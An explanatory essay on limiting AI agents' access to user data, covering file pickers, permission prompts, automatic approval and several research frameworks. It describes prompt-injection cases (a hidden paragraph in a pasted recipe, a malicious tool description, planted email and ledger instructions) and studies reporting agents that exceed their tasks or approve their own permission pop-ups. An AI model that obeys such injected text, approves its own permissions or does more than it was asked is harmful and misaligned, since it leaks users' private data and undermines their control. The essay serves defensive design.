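Leo copied a recipe from a website into the plan without noticing that it included a paragraph in white text. The paragraph contains instructions for any AI agent to find the reader's bank statements and contacts and send them all to a stranger. This example assumes that the model tries to follow the instructions in full.

With whole accounts connected, the agent could search all 2,000 documents for bank statements and copy the address book. It could send them out only if the product's approvals and checks allowed it. With only the grants in the table, the search fails because the agent has no reference to a bank statement. It also has no reference to the other 497 contacts, and the services refuse its requests even if the hidden paragraph persuades it to make them.

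The agent can still misuse what Leo did select.

| What the hidden text tells the agent to do | Do Leo's grants prevent it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the stranger a bank statement | Yes. He selected one document. | Nothing more is necessary. |
| Cancel next week's appointments | Yes. The calendar grant doesn't include deletion. | Nothing more is necessary. |
| Add the stranger to the calendar event | No. | Allow only the three guests on the event. |
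| Open a web address that contains the guests' details | No, if the agent has web access. | Turn off web access for the task. |
| Mention Sam's medicine in the invitation | No. | Leo reads the draft, or removes the note first. |
| Add a link to a fake payment page | No. | Leo reads the draft, or the system removes links. |

The appointments are safe only because the grant limited what the agent could do. If Leo had selected the same calendar with full access, the agent could have deleted every appointment.

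Many calendar services email everyone on an event's guest list. An agent that can write the event's description and choose its guests can therefore send a message to anyone, even without access to a mailbox. Permission to create one event should also fix the guest list.

An agent with web access could also leak data by requesting a page at an address such as `stranger.example/?guest=sam`. The stranger would then find Sam's name in the site's records. Anthropic acknowledges that Cowork's network limits don't cover web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or MCP connections. The fetching tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, which makes this leak harder. The agent doesn't need the web for an invitation once it has the plan.

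Anthropic describes two conditions for a successful injection. Claude must read material from outside the sources the user trusts, and it must be able to take an action that harms the user. The pasted recipe meets the first condition even though the document is Leo's own. A selected file is only as trustworthy as everything pasted into it, though people tend to think of their own files as safe. Leo would do better to remove Claude's ability to take harmful actions than to guess which paragraphs to trust.

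If he wants the agent to send the invitations too, the system could give it something like Yee's mail handles, one for each guest. Each would accept one plain-text message without attachments and then expire. The mail service would have to enforce these limits, because if the approved recipients were only listed in the agent's instructions, text in the recipe could lead the agent to ignore the list.

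Even with handles, the agent could still tell the other two guests about Sam's medicine. All three guests are approved recipients, and the agent legitimately read the note to plan the menu. No limit on addresses can prevent this, so Leo has to see the exact text and the recipients before anything is sent. If he saw only a "Send invitations?" button, he would have no chance to notice the disclosure.

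## When the agent has to find out what it needs, 2025 and 2026

Leo could choose his dinner plan because he knew which document it was. But often most of the work people give an agent is finding the right item. Suppose Nadia, who runs a small firm, tells an agent to "find the contract with our caterer and tell me when it ends". The signed contract is one of her 6,000 documents, a scan called `scan_0417.pdf` in her Downloads folder. Her Contracts folder holds 140 documents, including an unsigned draft with a different end date. A file picker is little help because Nadia would have to find the scan herself, and then she could read the date without the agent.

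A powerbox can handle needs that arise while a program is running, as long as the user recognizes the right item when the chooser opens. Nadia doesn't know which item to choose, and she can't find out until a person or program has looked through the other documents. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, attribute the difficulty to the agent's plan, which determines what access a task needs and changes as the work proceeds. The same goal can also require very different access under different plans. An agent could write a report from records on the user's own computer, or send those records to an outside service for analysis. If it plans to send them, giving it exactly the access its plan requires would permit a disclosure that the report didn't need.

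There are four common replies to this objection, and they leave Nadia's agent with very different access.

| Reply | What can the agent read? | What does Nadia have to do? | What goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a wider folder first | 140 documents | Choose the Contracts folder | The signed contract is somewhere else. |
| Let a separate search find candidates | One document | Pick from a short list | The search may miss the scan, and Nadia has to be there. |
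| Ask during the task | More with each request | Answer every request | She stops reading the requests. |
| Infer the grant from her sentence | Whatever the system infers | Check the result, or nothing | An accurate inference may cover all 6,000 documents. |

### A wider folder or a trusted search

If Nadia selects the Contracts folder, the agent will find the draft and may report the wrong date. A careful agent would mention that the draft is unsigned, and Nadia could then add Downloads. But each failed search gives her a reason to select something larger, and selecting the whole disk is the easiest way to make sure the agent can reach the file it needs.

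A folder also doesn't limit what the agent does inside it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. An agent with write access to Nadia's contracts might rename them or make unwanted corrections to the draft. She only wants a date, so read access is enough.

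A separate search program, running outside the agent's sandbox, could leave the agent with much less access. The agent would send it a query such as "signed contract with a caterer". The program would read all 6,000 documents and show Nadia the best matches, with enough of each for her to tell the scan from the draft. This would still be a powerbox, because her picking the scan would give the agent read access to that file, and the agent would learn nothing about the others.

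The search program still needs authority over every document, but it doesn't have to browse the web, send email or run code. It could also work without sending documents to another company. *CrabOS* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes an operating system for people and agents to share, with a service that indexes documents by wording and by meaning on the user's own machine. However, CrabOS offers this search to its agents directly rather than through a picker.

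There seems to be no published test of such a search with agents, so its practical value is uncertain. Finding Nadia's contract would require reading text from a scan and recognizing that "event food services" means catering. A language model could do both, but it would also read any malicious instructions in the 6,000 documents. Those instructions could make the model put a malicious document at the top of the list. They couldn't make the search program send files to a stranger if it had no network access, and Nadia would still have to choose the document.

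Picking one result also doesn't help with a question such as "Which of our contracts expires first?" The agent has to compare all the contracts, so Nadia would have to select every result or let the search program produce the answer itself.

### Asking during the task

The agent could instead start with no documents and request each one as it needs it. To ask for `scan_0417.pdf` by name, it would first need a list of file names, which can be private. Nadia would then answer permission prompts about files the agent had chosen, and a long search could produce dozens of prompts.

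Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's tests blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over the session. Anthropic used these results to support making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, but that interest doesn't easily explain the decline among the testers.

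Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

People who tire of prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts didn't explain what would happen; some involved both. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only problems, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

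Bucci and colleagues warn of the same progression in their delegation draft. A suspicious user begins by granting an agent very little access. The agent keeps asking for more, and the user, who nearly always agrees, soon clicks OK without much thought. Eventually the user grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions. An agent that starts with least authority can therefore end up with more access than a single well-chosen folder would have given it.

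More informative prompts help somewhat. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 39 when they also saw a chronological log of the agent's actions, and 29 when the display organized the same facts around the consequences. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the log and the consequence display could have been due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the consequence display.

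Fewer prompts would also help, if the right ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie each approval to one exact effect. Agents using these designs completed all 97 harmless tasks in a standard set, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. Simulated approvers answered the prompts, so the result shows that an agent can work with few interruptions, but not that people would read the prompts.

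*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. With one approval, Nadia could let the agent search Contracts and Downloads and then read the most likely match. This would work well for her as long as software, rather than the model, restricted the agent to those two folders.

### How AC4A turns a sentence into permissions

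A system could also work out the grant from Nadia's request, without asking her questions. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents an access control framework that can do this for agents that use either programming interfaces or web pages.

Each application describes its contents as a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` stands for everything in June 2026. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, such as reading, creating or changing, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month.

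When the agent calls a function, code from the application's developer calculates which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent already has and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the agent wants to read events from June 15 to July 15, and the calendar calculates permissions by the month. If the agent may read only June, the check is:

{June, July} − {June} = {July}

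July remains, so AC4A refuses the call. A more precise calendar could calculate the same request day by day.

Users can build permissions by hand from the tree or describe them in a sentence. In the researchers' example, someone types "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule", and a language model converts this into permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(July)`. The user can correct the result before it takes effect. The model can also infer permissions from a description of the task alone.

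These two uses of the model differ in who makes the choice. A person who types "July 2026" has chosen the month, and the model only translates it into AC4A's notation. If the person asks the agent to "find room for a meeting", the model has to decide which months matter, and the person may approve its choice without thinking about it.

AC4A offers four ways to handle a refusal:

- In Ask mode, the agent requests the missing permission from the user.
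- In Skip mode, it suggests a way to do without the item or asks how to proceed.
- In Infer mode, a language model drafts the missing permission and the user confirms it.
- In YOLO mode, short for "you only live once", the model drafts the permission and puts it into effect without asking.

Sharma and Grossman warn that prompt injection could manipulate the model that drafts permissions. They consider YOLO mode suitable only for experiments or situations where a log is enough protection.

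The researchers tested AC4A with two case studies. In a game of tic-tac-toe, they controlled whether an agent could see or delete the record of earlier games. In a flight-booking task with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet, an agent with permission to read June's events couldn't read July's or add an event on June 29. It could search for flights but needed further permissions to book one and to read the credit card. The researchers deliberately triggered the forbidden requests and created the permissions by hand, so the tests show that AC4A can enforce a permission but don't measure how often it correctly translates a sentence into one.

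The tic-tac-toe game also shows why translation can't solve Nadia's problem. The function that lists past games returns all of them, so it requires permission to read them all. By the same logic, an accurate translation of "find the contract" is permission to read all 6,000 documents. Sharma and Grossman leave the question of which permissions are good to other research.

AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them, so Nadia's agent could still read the documents next month. On web pages, the agent can see any part that nobody has linked to a permission. If a site changes its design, the permissions may no longer match the right parts of the page, and the agent could see private material.

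### General declarations and temporary task policies

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) confines MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest listing the general capabilities it could ever need, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`. The manifest alone doesn't give access to any file. When the agent runs, a consent dialog narrows the capability to a specific folder, and the server runs in an isolated container that includes only that folder.

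In one example, an agent writes documentation for a software project. The user lets one server read the code and write to the README file, and lets another contact a single documentation website. A malicious tool description then contains instructions to empty every file the agent reads and send the contents to a stranger's site. The container prevents both actions because the first server can't write to the code and the second can't reach the stranger's site.

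These dialogs are permission prompts, because the agent usually proposes the folder and the user approves it. A developer could turn them into powerboxes by having the user browse for the folder. Either way, someone has to name a folder, and Nadia doesn't know which one.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 to check them. They report 80.9% accuracy, but this is based on 21 verdicts, 17 of them favorable, because 74% of the developers never replied and some discussions were unfinished. In a separate check of 48 servers, the generated manifests agreed with the researchers' own on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the disagreements were capabilities the models had left out, which would make a server fail but would not expose anything.

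The containers blocked nine attacks that tried to reach resources outside their limits. They couldn't stop an attack that used a permitted tool to redirect a cryptocurrency payment. One tester approved all the permissions in these experiments, so the results don't show whether ordinary users would narrow a capability sensibly.

In *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) attach permissions to the user's task instead of to a tool. Their system, AgentSentry, controls agents that operate phone apps. When a user asks an agent to register for an app, AgentSentry recognizes the type of task and fills in a prepared policy, whose permissions end with the task. The agent may read email from the app's domain for a short time to get a verification code, but it may not send email.

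In the researchers' only demonstration, on an Android emulator, the verification email also contained an instruction to send the user's private messages to an attacker. The agent obeyed when it ran without AgentSentry, but when AgentSentry was running, it blocked the agent's attempt to send them and the registration still succeeded.

One demonstration shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it would choose the right policy for varied requests. Registration suits the mechanism unusually well because the system can predict who will send the code. Nadia's request doesn't indicate where the contract is. But it gives the agent no reason to send email or delete anything, so a task policy could sensibly limit the agent's actions even if it couldn't limit the search.

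### Predicting what the user would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce permission prompts by predicting how each person would answer them. The researchers included Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno, who had helped design access control gadgets in 2012.

Researchers recruited 205 people in the United States for an online study of about 18 minutes. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and made 20 sets of decisions about sharing information for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. Five of the 20 sets included information that the task didn't need. For each item, participants could choose to share it always, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it.

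The prediction model combined two methods. A language model received some of a person's earlier answers, along with details such as age and attitudes to privacy. A second program found participants who had answered similarly and used their choices as evidence. The researchers trained and tested this combination on 7,563 decisions from 181 people, always testing it on answers it hadn't been given.

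| Setting | Accuracy | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every decision | 85.1% | 100% |
| Predict only when highly confident | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The stricter setting would leave about three-quarters of the decisions to the user. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 cases, so a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model was right slightly less often, 66.9% of the time. It became useful by learning about the individual, and just one to four earlier answers raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

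The test also left out the answers that were hardest to automate. The researchers used only "always" and "never" as correct answers, but on average participants chose these for fewer than half of the items and wanted the assistant to ask again for the rest. A system that predicted those decisions instead of asking would override an explicit wish to be consulted.

Nadia's request would be among the harder ones. Accuracy was only 76.4% for cloud drives and 59.1% for payment details. The participants were also poor judges of what a task required. When they mistakenly believed that information was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time, so a model that perfectly predicted their choices would also share too much.

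### What a wrong "allow" costs

At full coverage, the model wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused (about 350) and wrongly denied 14.8% of those they had accepted (about 780). If the agent is wrongly denied access to Nadia's contract, she loses some time and can grant access herself. If it wrongly reads an employee's medical letter and passes on the contents, she can't undo the disclosure. If a wrong allow did ten times as much harm as a wrong denial, wrong allows would account for more than four-fifths of the total harm.

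The appropriate threshold follows from the two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user would allow a request, *A* the cost of a wrong allow and *D* the cost of a wrong denial. Allowing the request has the lower expected cost only when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pD*, or *p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*).

If wrongly allowing access is 19 times as harmful as wrongly denying it, the system should allow access only when it is more than 95% sure that doing so is right. It could use a much lower threshold for a music preference than for a passport. When it is unsure, it can also ask the user instead of denying access.

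If a program grants access to the contract because Nadia shared invoices last week, or because similar people shared their contracts, she hasn't designated the contract, even if the prediction is correct. She may have accepted the predictor in general, but that gives it authority to choose for her, and it can do so without her noticing. Prediction would fit a powerbox better if it only ordered the candidates in a picker. A mistake would then put the contract lower on the list, and Nadia would still grant access by selecting it.

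### When the agent can click the picker

All of this assumes that the user answers the picker or prompt. A computer-use agent might select the file itself, in which case the picker would provide no protection.

Agents on phones already answer permission requests themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) measured how often four models approved permission pop-ups that appeared during their tasks. For requests above the lowest risk level, the average approval rate ranged from 20.9% for a GPT model to 63.6% for a Gemini model. The models often pressed "Allow" to continue the task, without an attacker telling them to. A more cautious model would do this less often, but the user's protection would still depend on the model's judgment.

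The system therefore has to separate human input from agent input before either reaches the picker. The trusted path of 2012 accepted input only from physical devices, and that rule now has to exclude every channel through which an agent can click, type or speak. The operating system must label the source of each input, since an agent could lie about its identity. CrabOS identifies the caller of every operation itself and doesn't rely on what the caller claims to be.

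A simpler arrangement displays the picker where the agent can't operate it. If the agent works on a remote computer, the picker can appear on the user's phone. The agent shouldn't be able to see the picker either, because a screenshot would reveal the list of files that confinement was meant to hide.

Some people use voice control or other assistive software to click for them. They couldn't use a picker that rejected all software input, so the system needs a way to accept input from a tool the user has chosen for this purpose while still rejecting the agent's. This becomes difficult if the assistive tool is itself an agent.

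An agent can bypass a protected picker if it can get the same access elsewhere. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, give the example of a program whose sharing dialog has a security check but whose command-line version reaches the same data without one. They require the developer to list every route to a protected action and put a check on each. An approval for one route must not work on another, because their default settings may differ.

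The approval must also match what the user saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* calls for a trusted component to display the exact effect, so that the agent can't describe a whole folder as "the caterer's contract". Zhu and Wang add a check when the action takes effect, in case someone has replaced the file since the user approved it.

### Tasks that run while nobody is there

A picker can't help if the person who should answer it is asleep. Even when awake, people often use agents so that they can do something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users can't start a large task and walk away under the program's cautious default settings.

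When a task runs unattended, the user has to grant access beforehand, as with the scheduled access that Roesner and colleagues proposed. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock describes a design for such grants from the internet company Cloudflare. A responsible person writes a template for each kind of task, and each run gets temporary access based on it. A run can't do more than the template allows or more than whoever started it is authorized to do, and nothing the agent reads can widen its access.

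Silverlock's example is a nightly job that compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance channel. The template allows ten minutes and names the report, the ledgers and the channel. It also lets the agent contact the payment company's support desk. Once the agent requests the confidential report, the system cuts off the agent's access to the support desk and the payment company before releasing the report. Silverlock calls this one-way reduction in access a Trust Ratchet.

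One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to send the full account history to the support desk. The agent tries to send it, but both the software that runs its tools and the network block the attempt. The agent can still post the summary, but only as a status and totals in a fixed format without free text.

This works because the job uses the same sources every night. If an unattended agent needs another document, Silverlock's design requires a newly authorized task, so the agent would have to finish what it could and leave the rest for the morning. A log of earlier runs can show that a template is too narrow or too broad, but a person has to approve any change, which applies only to later runs. Repeated refusals alone don't justify adding access, because an attacker could cause them.

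### Passing a grant to a second agent

Nadia's agent might give the contract to another agent that specializes in legal language. The second agent's access should be no wider than the first's and should end when the first's does.

Bucci and colleagues consider it counterproductive to forbid agents to pass on access. The first agent could still share its login details, which may expose much more than the contract, or fetch the contents and relay them. Either way, only the first agent would appear in the records. Allowing it to pass on a narrower grant that Nadia can revoke separately leaves better evidence and gives the second agent less access.

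The records also help assign responsibility. If the second agent misuses the contract, Nadia can see that its access came through the agent she chose. The draft places responsibility with the people and companies behind the agents, because a program that exists for a few seconds can't be held accountable.

Even narrow grants can add up to more than the user wants. Wei and Xiong point out that if two agents may each make one purchase, together they can make two. If Nadia wants only one purchase, both agents have to share one limit. A limit on how many documents a group of agents may open during a search also has to be shared.

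### Small grants or the same reach as people

Silverlock argues for making an agent's access smaller "so there is less to judge in the first place". Yang and Ma, by contrast, want people and agents to take turns on the same work, and an agent can't take over properly if it has only the tools a developer thought to package for it. CrabOS is therefore meant to let agents do everything a person can do through the screen.

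Every action in CrabOS, whether by a person, an app or an agent, goes through one entry point. The system identifies who is acting, checks the policy, requests authorization if necessary and can record the action. Yang and Ma don't propose trusting agents as much as people, so a person's request to change the open document might go straight through, while a broad change by an agent might need approval. They left out a built-in command line because arbitrary commands could bypass the entry point.

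Both designs check each action and keep records. They differ mainly in how they handle needs that nobody anticipated. Under Silverlock's model, an agent can't use anything its template omits, while an agent in CrabOS can reach whatever the system offers unless a policy stops it.

CrabOS would be much more convenient for Nadia. Its agent could search everything, find the scan in Downloads and answer her, and the record would show which documents it had opened. But Nadia couldn't use the record to take back information that had already leaked, so auditing works better for changes, which she may be able to reverse, than for reading.

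Nadia's task could combine the two approaches, because it needs wide access to documents but almost no ability to act. The agent could read all 6,000 documents if the system first removed its access to email, the web and every other way of sending information to anyone but her. The agent would also have to discard what it had read, or a later task with web access could leak it. This would protect her better than prompts about individual files, though it would not be least authority in the usual sense. A malicious document could still make the agent give her the wrong date.

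Neither design has much supporting evidence yet. Yang and Ma's case studies compare how developers would build features in CrabOS and in other systems, but they don't include tests against attacks or with users. Silverlock describes an architecture and a worked example, and Cloudflare sells network services of the kind the architecture relies on.

Silverlock also acknowledges that the model doesn't solve the problem of an agent shared by several users. Suppose Nadia and her colleague Omar share one, and only Nadia may see the catering contract. If the agent has read it for her, Omar could learn the price by asking an ordinary question about the event budget. The company could run a separate agent for each of them, or limit the shared one to documents both may read, which would exclude the contract.
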